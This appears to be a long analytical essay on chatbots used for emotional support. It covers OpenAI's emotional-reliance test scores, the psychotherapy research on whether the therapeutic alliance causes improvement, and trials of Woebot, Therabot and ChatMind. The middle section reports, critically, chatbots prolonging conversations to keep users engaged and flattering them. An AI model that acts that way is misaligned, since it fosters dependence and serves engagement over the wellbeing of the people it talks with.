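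In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, and 0.03 per cent of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate is shaky because the pattern is rare. If a detector caught 90 per cent of such users and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, then among 100,000 users it would correctly flag 135 of the 150 overly attached users and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives and that small changes in method can change such figures considerably.

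After updating ChatGPT's default model that month, OpenAI estimated that responses in real conversations broke its guidelines on emotional reliance about 80 per cent less often. It also reported that clinicians who compared 507 responses judged that the new model gave 42 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model, and that compliance in an automated test rose from 50 to 97 per cent.

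According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model checks each response in the automated test against OpenAI's policy, and the score is the share of responses that comply. OpenAI chose hard cases that its existing models had not been answering ideally. A test made from an older model's failures will make that model look bad, and a replacement would probably score somewhat better even without being much safer overall. The automated score implies that violations fell by about 95 per cent, far more than the 42 per cent that clinicians found, although the clinicians compared the new model with a different predecessor.

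The clinicians' judgments were imprecise too. They agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, whereas two people who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. Trained experts therefore often disagree about what a good reply looks like, and an automated grader can't settle those disagreements.

Later scores show how much depends on the version of the test.

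| When OpenAI published the result | Model | Emotional reliance score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ChatGPT's default model from August 2025 | 0.507 |
| October 2025 | Updated model from October 2025 | 0.976 |
| November 2025 | The same August model | 0.688 |
| November 2025 | The same October model | 0.986 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 |
| August 2026, simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 |
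| August 2026, simulated conversations | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.961 |

The August 2025 model's score rose by 0.18 in two weeks without any reported change to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which has the November figures, also shows that test results can differ from results in real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a slower model that reasons before it answers, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test but better in early measurements of real conversations. OpenAI reported better test results for the next version, GPT-5.2.

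In the newer test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a simulated user keeps talking and reacts to what the chatbot says, which is closer to how reliance develops. Graders check every reply instead of only the last. The drop from 0.989 to 0.961 was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users. Still, if violations were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one violation about 20 per cent of the time at the higher score and about 55 per cent at the lower. The test conversations are deliberately hard, so ordinary ones should go much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in this test.

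### Care from products built for engagement

A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more has a reason to rate itself leniently. Vecchione and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Data & Society, argue that general-purpose chatbots have become mental health infrastructure, meaning that people depend on them as part of the available care, although the companies designed them to keep users engaged. They interviewed 18 American adults who used such chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of the participants also kept a diary for four weeks.

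Most had started with work or study and drifted into personal matters. They valued having a listener who was cheap, immediately available and nonjudgmental. They also noticed features that made it hard to stop. One complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word", and another told it to ask no more questions but still got a reply. A man who had regularly talked to his chatbot for hours felt something like withdrawal when he cut back, and called it an addiction.

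Interviews with users can't establish what a company intends. A chatbot may end its replies with a question because people rated such replies highly in training, rather than because anyone planned to keep users online. Vecchione and colleagues accept that some of these habits may emerge from training, but hold companies responsible because the results are foreseeable. Even OpenAI's sample reply to the user who prefers AI to people ends with a question that invites him to keep talking.

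The scores for GPT-5.1 Instant are more direct evidence about priorities. OpenAI described the model as more conversational than its predecessor and released it with a lower score for emotional reliance. However, the score was still far above the August model's, and OpenAI itself published the decline.

### What the psychologists' association advises

The American Psychological Association advises people not to use chatbots in place of a qualified professional, though it accepts that they may be a useful addition to that professional's care. It warns that a chatbot can create a "false sense of therapeutic alliance", because the relationship is one-sided whatever the user feels. It also lists signs of over-reliance people can watch for in themselves, such as hiding their use or preferring the chatbot to human company.

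The association also worries about flattery. Mitch Prinstein, one of its senior advisers, told Scientific American that therapy involves "gentle friction", which chatbots tend not to provide (*1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*). People who want to keep chatbots warm can distinguish warmth from flattery, since a kind friend can disagree with someone. The association's guide for users, released in June 2026, suggests that they ask the chatbot to challenge their thinking.

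Several participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study had already written standing instructions against flattery, but some had to keep correcting the chatbot. Vecchione and colleagues object that advising users to write such instructions leaves the work to them, and that they find it hardest when they are most distressed. They would rather have companies build in stopping points that users set themselves and make the chatbot ease off when a conversation becomes long or repetitive.

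### Harm that builds up over weeks

To apply a rule based on effects, someone has to establish what the effect was. Every reply the chatbot sent to the man who stopped ringing his brother might pass OpenAI's test. The chatbot may still have replaced his brother, or the man may have been ashamed of being out of work and would have stopped ringing anyway. Experiments can show how chatbots affect people on average, but a regulator looking at his case can't observe what he would have done without the chatbot.

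Psychologists report both harms and benefits among patients who use chatbots. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36 per cent said patients were developing some dependency, and 41 per cent said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. These are percentages of psychologists, so they don't show how many patients became dependent. Only about 6 per cent of invited psychologists completed the survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so.

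Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as the harm, either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but found no good evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A law against causing "addiction" to a chatbot could fail because there is no agreed test for it.

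For these reasons, rules will mostly have to govern conduct. A regulator can read a transcript and see whether the chatbot asked another question after the user said goodnight, without proving that the question harmed anyone. OpenAI's scores also measure conduct, since they record whether a reply breaks a policy, not whether anyone became dependent. But conduct rules can target the wrong behaviour, so someone still has to show that what they forbid tends to cause harm.

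That work shouldn't be left to the companies. Vecchione and colleagues call for publicly funded evaluations, access to conversation data for independent researchers, and reports to state attorneys general that include how often detection systems raise false alarms or miss real problems. California's new audits of companion chatbots are a step in this direction, but they cover only children's safety. Outside checks also create a privacy risk, because the records that would reveal dependence are some of the most private things people write. Researchers would need strict limits on what they could see.

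### When watching for distress becomes assessment

To apply OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance, a system has to assess whether a user's attachment is exclusive and whether it is damaging their relationships or work. That requires some information about how the user lives and how that has changed. OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs of self-harm and violence from separate conversations. A clinician does something similar when taking a history and estimating risk.

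A duty to prevent harm can therefore push a chatbot towards work that a no-therapy rule reserves for professionals. The duty also conflicts with the proposal to erase past chats, since a chatbot that forgets each conversation can't notice that the man is mentioning his brother less and less. Companies could keep the records for monitoring and hide them from the chatbot, but users who thought their chats had been erased might feel deceived.

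The American Psychological Association faces the same difficulty. It sees no consensus that chatbots can assess clinical risk, yet it asks developers to detect and interrupt harmful conversations. Both positions can be right if noticing danger takes less skill than assessing it. A teacher who sees that a pupil has stopped eating can tell a parent or the school nurse without diagnosing an eating disorder.

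A chatbot can usually alert only the user. Vecchione and colleagues want companies to build ways to transfer people who use a chatbot heavily while in serious distress to a human, and to report how long the transfer takes. But someone has to be available to take over, at a price the person can afford. One of their participants told the online therapy service BetterHelp that money was the problem, and couldn't afford the lower rate it offered either.

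## Whether the alliance causes improvement

People who hope a warm chatbot will work like therapy, and people who fear it will, both assume that the relationship is part of what makes therapy work. The working alliance is the most researched of the common factors, and its correlation with improvement is one of the most consistent findings in the field. Researchers have found it much harder to show that a good alliance causes patients to improve.

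### A steady correlation of 0.28

A 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 independent samples, with more than 30,000 patients, from studies published over four decades. Patients with a stronger alliance improved more, with an average correlation of r = 0.278 (d = 0.579). The correlation was negative in only 2 per cent of the samples. A smaller meta-analysis in 2011 found the same average correlation to three decimal places.

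The correlation is similar for every major kind of therapy, and it barely depends on whether the patient, the therapist or an observer rates the alliance. It is weaker among people treated for substance use or eating disorders. For therapy by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation was 0.275 across 23 samples, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the therapist being in the same room. Most of these patients were following online courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, often with a therapist guiding them, so the result is poor evidence about software on its own.

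Squaring the correlation of 0.278 gives 0.077, so the alliance explains about 8 per cent of the variance in improvement. This is weak support for the popular claim that the relationship "drives" therapy, but it doesn't refute it. The figure describes differences between patients, not a share of any one patient's recovery. The remaining 92 per cent can't all be credited to technique, because it includes measurement error and every other difference between patients, such as how ill they were and what happened in their lives. If alliance and improvement both follow bell curves, a correlation of this size means that about 59 per cent of patients with an above-average alliance improve more than average, compared with 41 per cent of those with a below-average one.

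The figure could also understate the alliance's effect. In *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a trial for generalised anxiety disorder, patients in both treatments ended with an average alliance of about 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and most scores were close to that. When nearly everyone reports a good alliance, researchers are comparing good alliances with very good ones, and they learn little about what would happen to someone who had none. The trial has no alliance scores for patients on the waiting list because they had no therapist to rate.

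### Why patients with a good alliance might improve anyway

Suppose the woman who avoids the underground manages her first stop, feels less afraid that week, and decides that her therapist is very good. Her improvement came first and the alliance followed. Or suppose she gets on with most people and recovers quickly from most setbacks. She would score well on both alliance and improvement even if neither affected the other. Patients often rate both the alliance and their own symptoms, so a good mood on the day could improve both ratings.

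Alliance ratings correlate more strongly with outcome when patients give them late in therapy, which hints that improvement may partly cause good ratings. In Flückiger and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.30 for ratings near the end of therapy, when patients knew whether they felt better, and 0.22 for ratings in the first five sessions. (These figures come from a more conservative model than the overall 0.278.) Reverse causation need not explain the whole gap, because two measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly anyway. The early correlation still corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variance in outcome.

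In *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (2020), Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues looked at whether the correlation disappears once researchers adjust for other differences. They found 60 samples, with 6,061 participants, in which researchers had reported the correlation and measured possible confounders. Some researchers had adjusted for what patients were like at the start, some for other aspects of therapy, such as how competently the therapist delivered the treatment, and some for both. With or without the adjustments, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.31.

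This is strong evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that less severely ill patients both like their therapists more and get better faster. But researchers can adjust only for what was measured, and few questionnaires would capture a general ability to recover from setbacks.

Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, avoided that problem by comparing patients with themselves. They analysed session-by-session results from the first seven sessions for 5,350 patients in 17 studies across nine countries. They tested whether a patient who rated the alliance higher than she usually did had milder symptoms than usual at the start of the next session. A stable trait such as sociability can't produce that pattern, because it doesn't change from week to week.

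The effect ran in both directions. When the alliance was one standard deviation above a patient's own average, her symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower. For a patient whose weekly symptom score typically varies by four points, that would predict an improvement of about a quarter of a point. When a patient's symptoms were one standard deviation worse than usual at the start of a session, she rated the alliance 0.148 standard deviations lower at the end of it.

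Reverse causation looks more than twice as strong here, but the comparison is unfair because the effect of symptoms on the alliance usually had only a 50-minute session to fade, while the effect of the alliance on symptoms had to last about a week. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues describe an upward spiral, in which feeling better and working well together reinforce each other. The alliance's effect on symptoms was weaker in patients with more severe symptoms, so the most distressed patients seem to gain least from an unusually good session.

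A quarter of a point a week could add up over a course of treatment if good sessions led to more good sessions, but the evidence for that is weak. A better-than-usual alliance in one session barely predicted one in the next, and the result wasn't statistically significant. Comparing patients with themselves also doesn't rule out causes that change from week to week. For example, a patient who learns on Monday that she got a job may think better of Tuesday's session and also sleep better until the next one.

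Newer studies haven't resolved the matter. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* (Rilveria, 2026) followed 54 pairs of clients and therapists in the Philippines for eight to ten sessions. A better-than-usual alliance mainly predicted how good people thought the next session was. There was less support for an effect on how ill the client seemed, but a sample of 54 pairs could easily miss an effect as small as 0.065. *Internet‐Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy With Interoceptive Exposure for Panic Disorder* reported correlations of 0.06 to 0.28 between clients' weekly alliance ratings and the outcome. None was significant, but at most 34 people answered in any week, too few for a correlation of 0.28 to be significant.

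*Therapeutic Change May Begin before the Therapist and Patient Ever Meet* (2025) reports that changes in the alliance before treatment begins predict how patients fare. An alliance with someone the patient has never met can only be an expectation. Some of what the questionnaires record as a relationship may therefore be hope, which is a separate common factor.

### Therapists who are better at it

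A sociable patient might form a good alliance with any therapist. But if therapists who form better alliances than their colleagues also have patients who recover more, the patients' temperaments are less likely to explain the difference.

Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, tested this indirectly with 827 results from 152 studies, using the number of patients per therapist in each study. If one therapist treats 50 patients, differences in the alliance come mostly from the patients. If 50 therapists treat one patient each, the therapists also contribute to the differences. If the therapists' contribution matters, the correlation between alliance and outcome should vary with this ratio. The correlation did vary with it, even after controlling for the study's design, the questionnaire, who did the rating and whether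 patients had a personality disorder.

That supports the view that the alliance has some effect, but therapists who are good at forming one may also be good at explaining a treatment or choosing the right exercise, and those skills could account for some of the improvement. Research on chatbots has a related problem, because everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot has, in effect, the same therapist. Differences in how they rate the chatbot therefore come largely from the users, so a correlation between those ratings and improvement would be especially hard to interpret.

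Some researchers have used instrumental variables, a method from economics. They look for an instrument, something that changes the alliance but couldn't affect the outcome in any other way, and use it as a substitute for random assignment. According to *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder*, an analysis of this kind also supports the link. The method depends on a valid instrument, but most things that improve an alliance, such as better training, could plausibly help patients in other ways too.

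### Five tests for a cause

Cuijpers and colleagues set out in 2019 what it would take to show that any ingredient of therapy causes recovery. They list five requirements.

| Requirement | How the alliance does |
|---|---|
| It changes before the outcome does | Session-by-session studies support this, but improvement also precedes a better alliance |
| More of it brings more improvement | The correlations fit, but few researchers have tested this directly |
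| No third variable explains both | The link survives the adjustments tried so far; unmeasured causes remain possible |
| Experiments that change it also change the outcome | Almost no evidence |
| A theory explains how it works | Several do, including Wampold's contextual model |

They concluded that no factor, common or specific, meets all five. Cognitive therapy, for example, is supposed to work by changing distorted thoughts. Cuijpers and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 26 studies in which patients' thinking became less distorted as their depression lifted. But it generally improved about as much when they had another therapy or took antidepressants. Distorted thinking might be the cause of depression that every treatment corrects, or merely a symptom that clears up with the rest. So a defender of no-therapy rules can't dismiss the alliance as unproven and still treat technique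 as proven.

Researchers often look for mechanisms by testing for mediation, which means checking whether a therapy's apparent benefit shrinks once they statistically hold the suspected ingredient constant. *Associations between treatment credibility, patient expectancies, working alliance and symptom trajectory* cites a review in which 70 per cent of the studies that tested the alliance this way found that it was a mediator. But Cuijpers and colleagues point out that a mediator can be a stand-in for something else that nobody measured.

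The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet. Flückiger and colleagues think a direct experiment is impossible, because nobody could ethically assign patients to a bad alliance and one person can't administer an alliance to another. Cuijpers and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They suggest randomly instructing some therapists to keep the alliance steady and others to strengthen it over the course of treatment, so that no patient gets a bad alliance.

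Such an experiment would still need instructions that change the alliance. According to longform.social's *How important is the therapeutic relationship?*, in the first studies that had therapists adopt either a warm or a neutral style, patients rated the alliance equally highly in both. If that result holds up, warmth and alliance are more separate than they sound. This would fit Bordin's definition, since a reserved therapist can still agree on goals and tasks with a patient. Making a chatbot warmer would then not necessarily strengthen the alliance as Bordin defined it.

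### Trials that add or remove a technique

Researchers can experiment on techniques much more easily than on the alliance. In a component trial, they randomly assign patients to an existing treatment or to the same treatment with one part removed or added. If therapy works mainly through common factors, the change shouldn't affect outcomes much.

Cuijpers and colleagues describe a 2001 meta-analysis of 27 trials that tested whether removing or adding part of a treatment changed its results. It found no difference. A second meta-analysis, of 66 trials, found that removing a part made no significant difference but adding one helped slightly. In a third, of 16 trials for depression, the full treatments did better than the reduced ones, with an effect size of 0.21.

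These trials are far too small to answer the question. A difference of about 0.24 is roughly the smallest that matters to a depressed patient, and a trial needs 548 patients to detect it reliably. Trials comparing cognitive behavioural therapy with another therapy for depression had an average of 52 patients, which gave them about a one-in-seven chance of detecting it. Most of the component comparisons in the third meta-analysis had less than a tenth of the patients they needed, and only one of the 16 trials had a low risk of bias. Trials this small would probably produce a run of non-significant results whether or not the techniques work.

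Some components of therapy seem to help. In three trials for depression, patients did better when therapists not only worked on their thoughts but also added behavioural activation, which gets people to do more of what they find rewarding. Pooling all component trials hides such cases because it averages useful components with useless ones. Even a large trial in which a technique proved useless would be only indirect evidence that the alliance causes improvement, since it would rule out one other explanation and leave many more.

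Comparisons between whole therapies are also less uniform than the Dodo bird verdict suggests. For post-traumatic stress, one meta-analysis found that a treatment using guided eye movements beat cognitive behavioural therapy by 0.43. In another, on psychotic disorders, supportive counselling did about as well as the other therapies, but befriending, which is mostly friendly conversation, did worse by 0.37. Befriending is probably the closest thing in this literature to a chatbot that only offers friendly company.

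Researchers' preferences complicate the evidence. Across 29 meta-analyses, the correlation between a research team's belief in a treatment and that treatment's results was 0.26, nearly as large as the correlation between alliance and outcome.

### Sham needles and a warm acupuncturist

The best-known experiment on warmth comes from outside psychotherapy. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) recruited 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed digestion. The researchers wanted to separate the components of the placebo effect, but the patients thought they had joined an ordinary placebo-controlled trial of acupuncture. For the first three weeks nobody received real acupuncture. The sham needles retracted into their handles instead of piercing the skin.

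The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three groups. The first group waited. The second had sham acupuncture twice a week from a licensed acupuncturist, who spent less than five minutes on introductions, said that they "knew what to do", and explained that they had instructions not to converse. The third had the same sham acupuncture in the same rooms, but began with a 45-minute conversation in which the acupuncturist asked about the patient's symptoms, relationships, way of life and understanding of what the illness meant. The acupuncturist listened actively, repeated the patient's words, said that they could understand how difficult the condition must be, spent 20 seconds in thoughtful silence, and expressed confidence in the treatment. The script prohibited relaxation exercises, cognitive behavioural techniques and counselling, so this group got something close to reflective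 listening without any recognised psychological method.

| After three weeks | Waiting list | Sham needles, little contact | Sham needles, warm contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate relief of symptoms | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Average fall in symptom score (scale of 0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |

The warm group did better than the low-contact group by about half a standard deviation on the trial's main measure, a seven-point scale of overall improvement. Sham needles without the warmth did not reduce symptom severity significantly more than waiting did. The benefit of the warm version lasted among patients who stayed on sham treatment for three more weeks.

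This experiment was randomised, so neither reverse causation nor a patient's cheerful temperament can explain the result. But it doesn't show which part of the warm treatment caused it. The warm group got far more of the acupuncturist's time. They also met someone who seemed to know the job, so *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* treats the trial as a test of competence and warmth together. Kaptchuk and colleagues leave it to future research to separate these elements. Part of the gap may also reflect harm in the low-contact group, since a practitioner who says they aren't allowed to talk is colder than most real ones.

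Patients' beliefs about their treatment suggest one way the warmth may have worked. After six weeks, 84 per cent of the warm group thought their acupuncture was genuine, compared with 56 per cent of the low-contact group. A friendly, confident practitioner seems to have helped patients keep believing in the treatment. If that is how the relief came about, the warmth worked by strengthening patients' expectations of the treatment, so it depended on there being one. The study had no group that received the conversation without the needles, which would have been the closest match to a chatbot that only listens.

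All the outcomes were patients' own reports about an illness with no objective measure of severity. That limits what we can conclude from the trial about conditions with clear physical signs, but it matters less for anxiety and depression, which clinicians also assess mainly by asking patients about their symptoms.

Other evidence of this kind is mixed. *Placebos as a Source of Agency* mentions a second experiment, on chronic low back pain, in which extra time and support again improved patients' outcomes. But *Expectancy after the first treatment and response to acupuncture* notes that recent acupuncture studies have not replicated an earlier finding that patients of more empathic practitioners do better.

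### Empathy is not a separate line of evidence

Meta-analytic results for empathy are similar to those for the alliance. In their 2011 meta-analysis, Elliott and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between a therapist's empathy and the client's improvement. An American Psychological Association task force later called empathy and the alliance "demonstrably effective" elements of the relationship, but Cuijpers and colleagues consider this too optimistic. The evidence on empathy is also correlational, and the same rival explanations apply.

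The two results may overlap, so adding them together could overstate how much the relationship explains. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) reports that the alliance correlated at 0.50 with how empathic the therapist seemed, across 45 studies, and at 0.59 with how genuine the therapist seemed, across 13 studies. When the same person rates all three, the ratings may largely reflect one overall impression of a good therapist.

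The higher figure for genuineness is relevant to chatbot design. Patients who believe their therapist is sincere tend to report a strong alliance, but users may be unsure whether a chatbot means what it says.

### Wampold's reply

Bruce Wampold and his co-authors know these objections. Laska and colleagues complained in 2014 that the field often dismisses evidence for common factors as "unscientific" or ranks it so low that important data go unnoticed. They wanted to keep treatments that have done well in trials but count other kinds of evidence too. The 2018 meta-analysis, which Wampold co-wrote, calls the alliance a "moderate causal facilitative factor" based on studies that follow patients over time, but concedes that such studies don't establish causation in the experimental sense.

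We know that smoking causes lung cancer, even though nobody randomly assigned people to smoke for 30 years. Cuijpers and colleagues use the same example to show how hard it is to trace a mechanism in full. But smokers get lung cancer many times more often than non-smokers, and few hidden differences between people could produce so wide a gap. Such differences could much more easily explain the correlation of 0.28 between alliance and improvement.

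Defenders of common factors also offer two explanations for trials in which one therapy beats another. One is that the losing treatment often wasn't a bona fide therapy, meaning one that is based on psychological principles, regarded by the profession as a real option, and delivered by trained therapists. The other is that the researchers favoured the winner. Both things happen, but the first explanation doesn't fit the eye-movement result well, because cognitive behavioural therapy is clearly a bona fide therapy.

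The bona fide defence also creates a problem for anyone who wants to apply the theory to chatbots. If befriending did badly in psychosis because friendly conversation isn't a real treatment, then the theory gives no reason to expect much from a friendly chatbot either. A defender can't easily discount the befriending trials for that reason and also claim that companionship is enough.

### Whether "common" and "specific" are the right categories

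A more radical response is to give up the distinction between common and specific ingredients of therapy. *Almost 90 Years of Common Factors* (2025) argues that the distinction is arbitrary and may do harm, because it discourages clinicians from deliberately targeting some of the most effective mechanisms identified by research. On this view, an ingredient that plays the common role in one treatment can play the specific role in another treatment, or for another patient.

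The argument distinguishes the trait-like part of the alliance from the state-like part. The trait-like part is a person's general ability to form satisfying relationships, which they bring to therapy. The state-like part is what changes during treatment. For example, a man might start therapy expecting everyone to lose interest in him. His therapist notices when he withdraws and raises it with him, and over some months he learns that a relationship can survive a disagreement. The alliance is the main technique in his treatment, whereas exposure is the main technique for a woman who avoids trains. Her alliance with her therapist may only need to be good enough to get her onto the platform.

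This proposal would explain the mixed evidence, since an ingredient that is central for some patients and incidental for others will have a modest average correlation with improvement. It would also explain why researchers disagree about how much each ingredient contributes. *Development and Validation of the Psychotherapeutic Effectiveness Attribution Questionnaire (PEAQ-12)* cites estimates of technique's share of change that range from 1 to 15 per cent. But the proposal is a framework, and testing it would require the same experiments that are missing for the theory it would replace.

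The method reading of a no-therapy rule assumes that someone can list therapy's procedures and leave kindness off the list. This assumption is doubtful if a therapist can use the relationship itself as a procedure, because a chatbot could then follow the same procedure with only attentive, friendly replies.

### What is left of the first premise

The argument that a warm chatbot is therapeutic whatever it is called starts from the premise that common factors account for much of therapy's benefit. Writers on AI often treat this premise as settled. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, for instance, calls it "widely accepted" that common factors contribute significantly to therapy's success.

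The premise is fairly well supported as a claim about all the common factors taken together, mainly by the trials of supportive therapy for depression. But nobody has shown how much of the benefit comes from feeling understood, and the session-by-session results suggest that the alliance itself contributes little from one week to the next.

Kaptchuk's trial supports a narrower premise, that a treatment people believe in gives them more relief when a warm and confident person delivers it. A chatbot that explains panic and proposes a first train ride could at least try to deliver a treatment this way, but one that only says kind things has no treatment for its warmth to strengthen. This should also reassure legislators who worry that any kind reply to a distressed person amounts to treatment, because there is little evidence that kindness alone has the effects of therapy.

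Chatbots may make the missing experiment possible. A researcher can't ask a therapist to be warm to half of their patients and flat with the rest while keeping everything else the same. But a chatbot can give two groups identical advice at the same length and speed, using a warm style for one group and a neutral style for the other.

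## Whether people form an alliance with software and benefit from it

Few trials have tested whether a chatbot's warmth helps people get better. Most measure either how close users feel to a chatbot or whether people who have one feel better than people who don't. Even combined, these two kinds of result don't show that users with a stronger bond improve more, or that the bond is the reason they improve, though writers often cite them together as evidence that it is.

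### Agreeing that a program cares about you

Woebot delivered cognitive behavioural therapy through short scripted conversations. Participants in its first trial (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) called it "he", "a friend" and a "fun little dude", but the researchers did not measure the alliance. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, using a twelve-item version of the Working Alliance Inventory with "therapist" replaced by "Woebot". The chatbot itself asked users the questions within five days of their first conversation.

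The 36,070 people who answered rated the bond 3.84 out of 5 on average. Darcy and colleagues compared this with earlier studies of human therapists, which found scores of 4.0 for individual cognitive behavioural therapy and 3.8 for group therapy after two to eight weeks of treatment. The scores for individual items are more informative than the average.

| Statement (shortened) | Part of the alliance | Average, 1 to 5 |
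|---|---|---|
| Woebot and I respect each other | Bond | 4.20 |
| Woebot likes me | Bond | 3.89 |
| Woebot cares about me even when it disapproves of what I do | Bond | 3.54 |
| We are working towards goals we both agreed on | Goal | 3.54 |
| Our work gives me new ways of looking at my problem | Task | 2.93 |
| I am clearer about how I might change | Task | 2.53 |

It is hard to know what people meant when they agreed that Woebot cared about them. Woebot told its users that it was a robot, so most of them presumably didn't believe they had made a friend. Some may have meant it the way a reader might say that a character in a novel would have liked them. Others were perhaps rating how kindly the messages were worded, or being polite because the question came from Woebot. Anyone who thought the question made no sense could not say so on the five-point scale.

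This makes the comparison with human therapists unreliable, because two groups can give the same score and mean different things by it. A parent thinking of a child and an owner thinking of a dog might both give "he loves me" a 5, though the relationships are different.

The sample was also biased towards Woebot. Only about one in five eligible users completed the questionnaires, and people who disliked the app had little reason to stay and rate it. All the researchers worked for Woebot's maker, and they acknowledge this and the lack of a direct comparison group as limitations.

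Still, other studies have found similar results. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), some of them from the company behind Wysa, reported an average bond score of 3.98 among 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, which used interviews and diaries, 18 of 26 participants described a light or strong emotional bond with at least one chatbot. It is therefore well established that users report a bond. It is more doubtful that they have a working alliance in Bordin's sense, because Woebot's users gave their lowest score to the item on how they might change.

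### Therabot and its waiting list

In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth published the trial that people cite most often. Their chatbot, Therabot, generates its replies with a language model instead of following a script. They recruited 210 American adults who had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks. The others went on a waiting list and got access after the study ended at eight weeks.

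After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety scores had fallen by 2.3 and 0.1. By eight weeks, scores on the eating disorder measure had fallen by 10.2 and 3.7. People with Therabot were still doing better on all three measures a month after the treatment period.

Participants sent an average of 260 messages. Awesome Capital's *mental health ai chatbot rivals human* (2025) reproduces a press report that says their alliance ratings were comparable to the norms for outpatient psychotherapy. Out of a maximum of 7, they gave Therabot 5.4 for feeling better after a session and 4.9 for being similar to a real therapist. In The Brighter Side's *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care*, Jacobson says participants used Therabot for an average of six hours, which he equates with eight therapy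 sessions, and compares the results with those of the best cognitive therapy. That comparison is between separate studies, since nobody in this trial saw a therapist.

Dartmouth staff also reviewed the conversations and could step in if a participant was in danger or Therabot replied badly. Heinz said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI agent is "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". So the trial tested a chatbot with supervision that people who download an app at home usually don't have.

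The waiting list is the larger problem for anyone interested in the alliance. People with Therabot got therapeutic techniques, hours of attentive replies, a reason to expect improvement, and possibly a bond. People on the waiting list got none of these, and they knew it. The difference between the groups combines the effects of all four, so it can't be used to tell how much each contributed. It may also partly reflect disappointment among people on the waiting list, or their putting off other help while they waited for the app.

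The alliance scores don't help with this, because only one group had a chatbot to rate. The Mental Elf lists three reasons that Heinz and colleagues suggest for why Therabot worked: its basis in established psychotherapies, access at any hour, and open-ended, personalised dialogue. The last might strengthen a bond, but it might equally make the advice fit better.

### A therapy chatbot against ordinary ChatGPT

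A better comparison gives the control group a chatbot too. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ChatGPT, or to no chatbot. None was in psychiatric treatment, and the researchers did not specifically recruit people seeking it.

ChatMind follows solution-focused therapy. It asks what the problem is and what the person hopes for, then steers them towards a small step that would improve things. The ChatGPT group had no such structure and talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes.

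After three weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen 2.7 points more in the ChatMind group (d = 0.47) and 2.5 points more in the ChatGPT group (d = 0.44) than in the group with no chatbot. Both differences are somewhat below the about 3.3 points that researchers usually treat as the smallest difference a patient would notice. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or the effect of depression on daily life.

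ChatMind, which was built for therapy, and ChatGPT, which was not, differed very little in their effect on symptoms (d = 0.03). This is the most direct evidence so far that an assistant not built for therapy can relieve symptoms about as well as one that was. But the trial was too small to show that the two are equivalent. The plausible range runs from a medium advantage for ChatMind (0.46) to nearly as large an advantage for ChatGPT (0.39). More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey. The comparison of ChatGPT with no chatbot was exploratory and needs repeating.

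Kuta and colleagues told the ChatGPT group to talk as if to an AI therapy chatbot, so the participants gave ChatGPT that role, as Sophie Rottenberg did when she named her chatbot Harry. Nobody analysed ChatGPT's replies. It might have mostly expressed sympathy, or it might have offered thought records and breathing exercises, which a method rule would forbid. Kuta and colleagues didn't measure the alliance, and their control group, which waited for a survey, controlled for attention and hope no better than Therabot's waiting list did.

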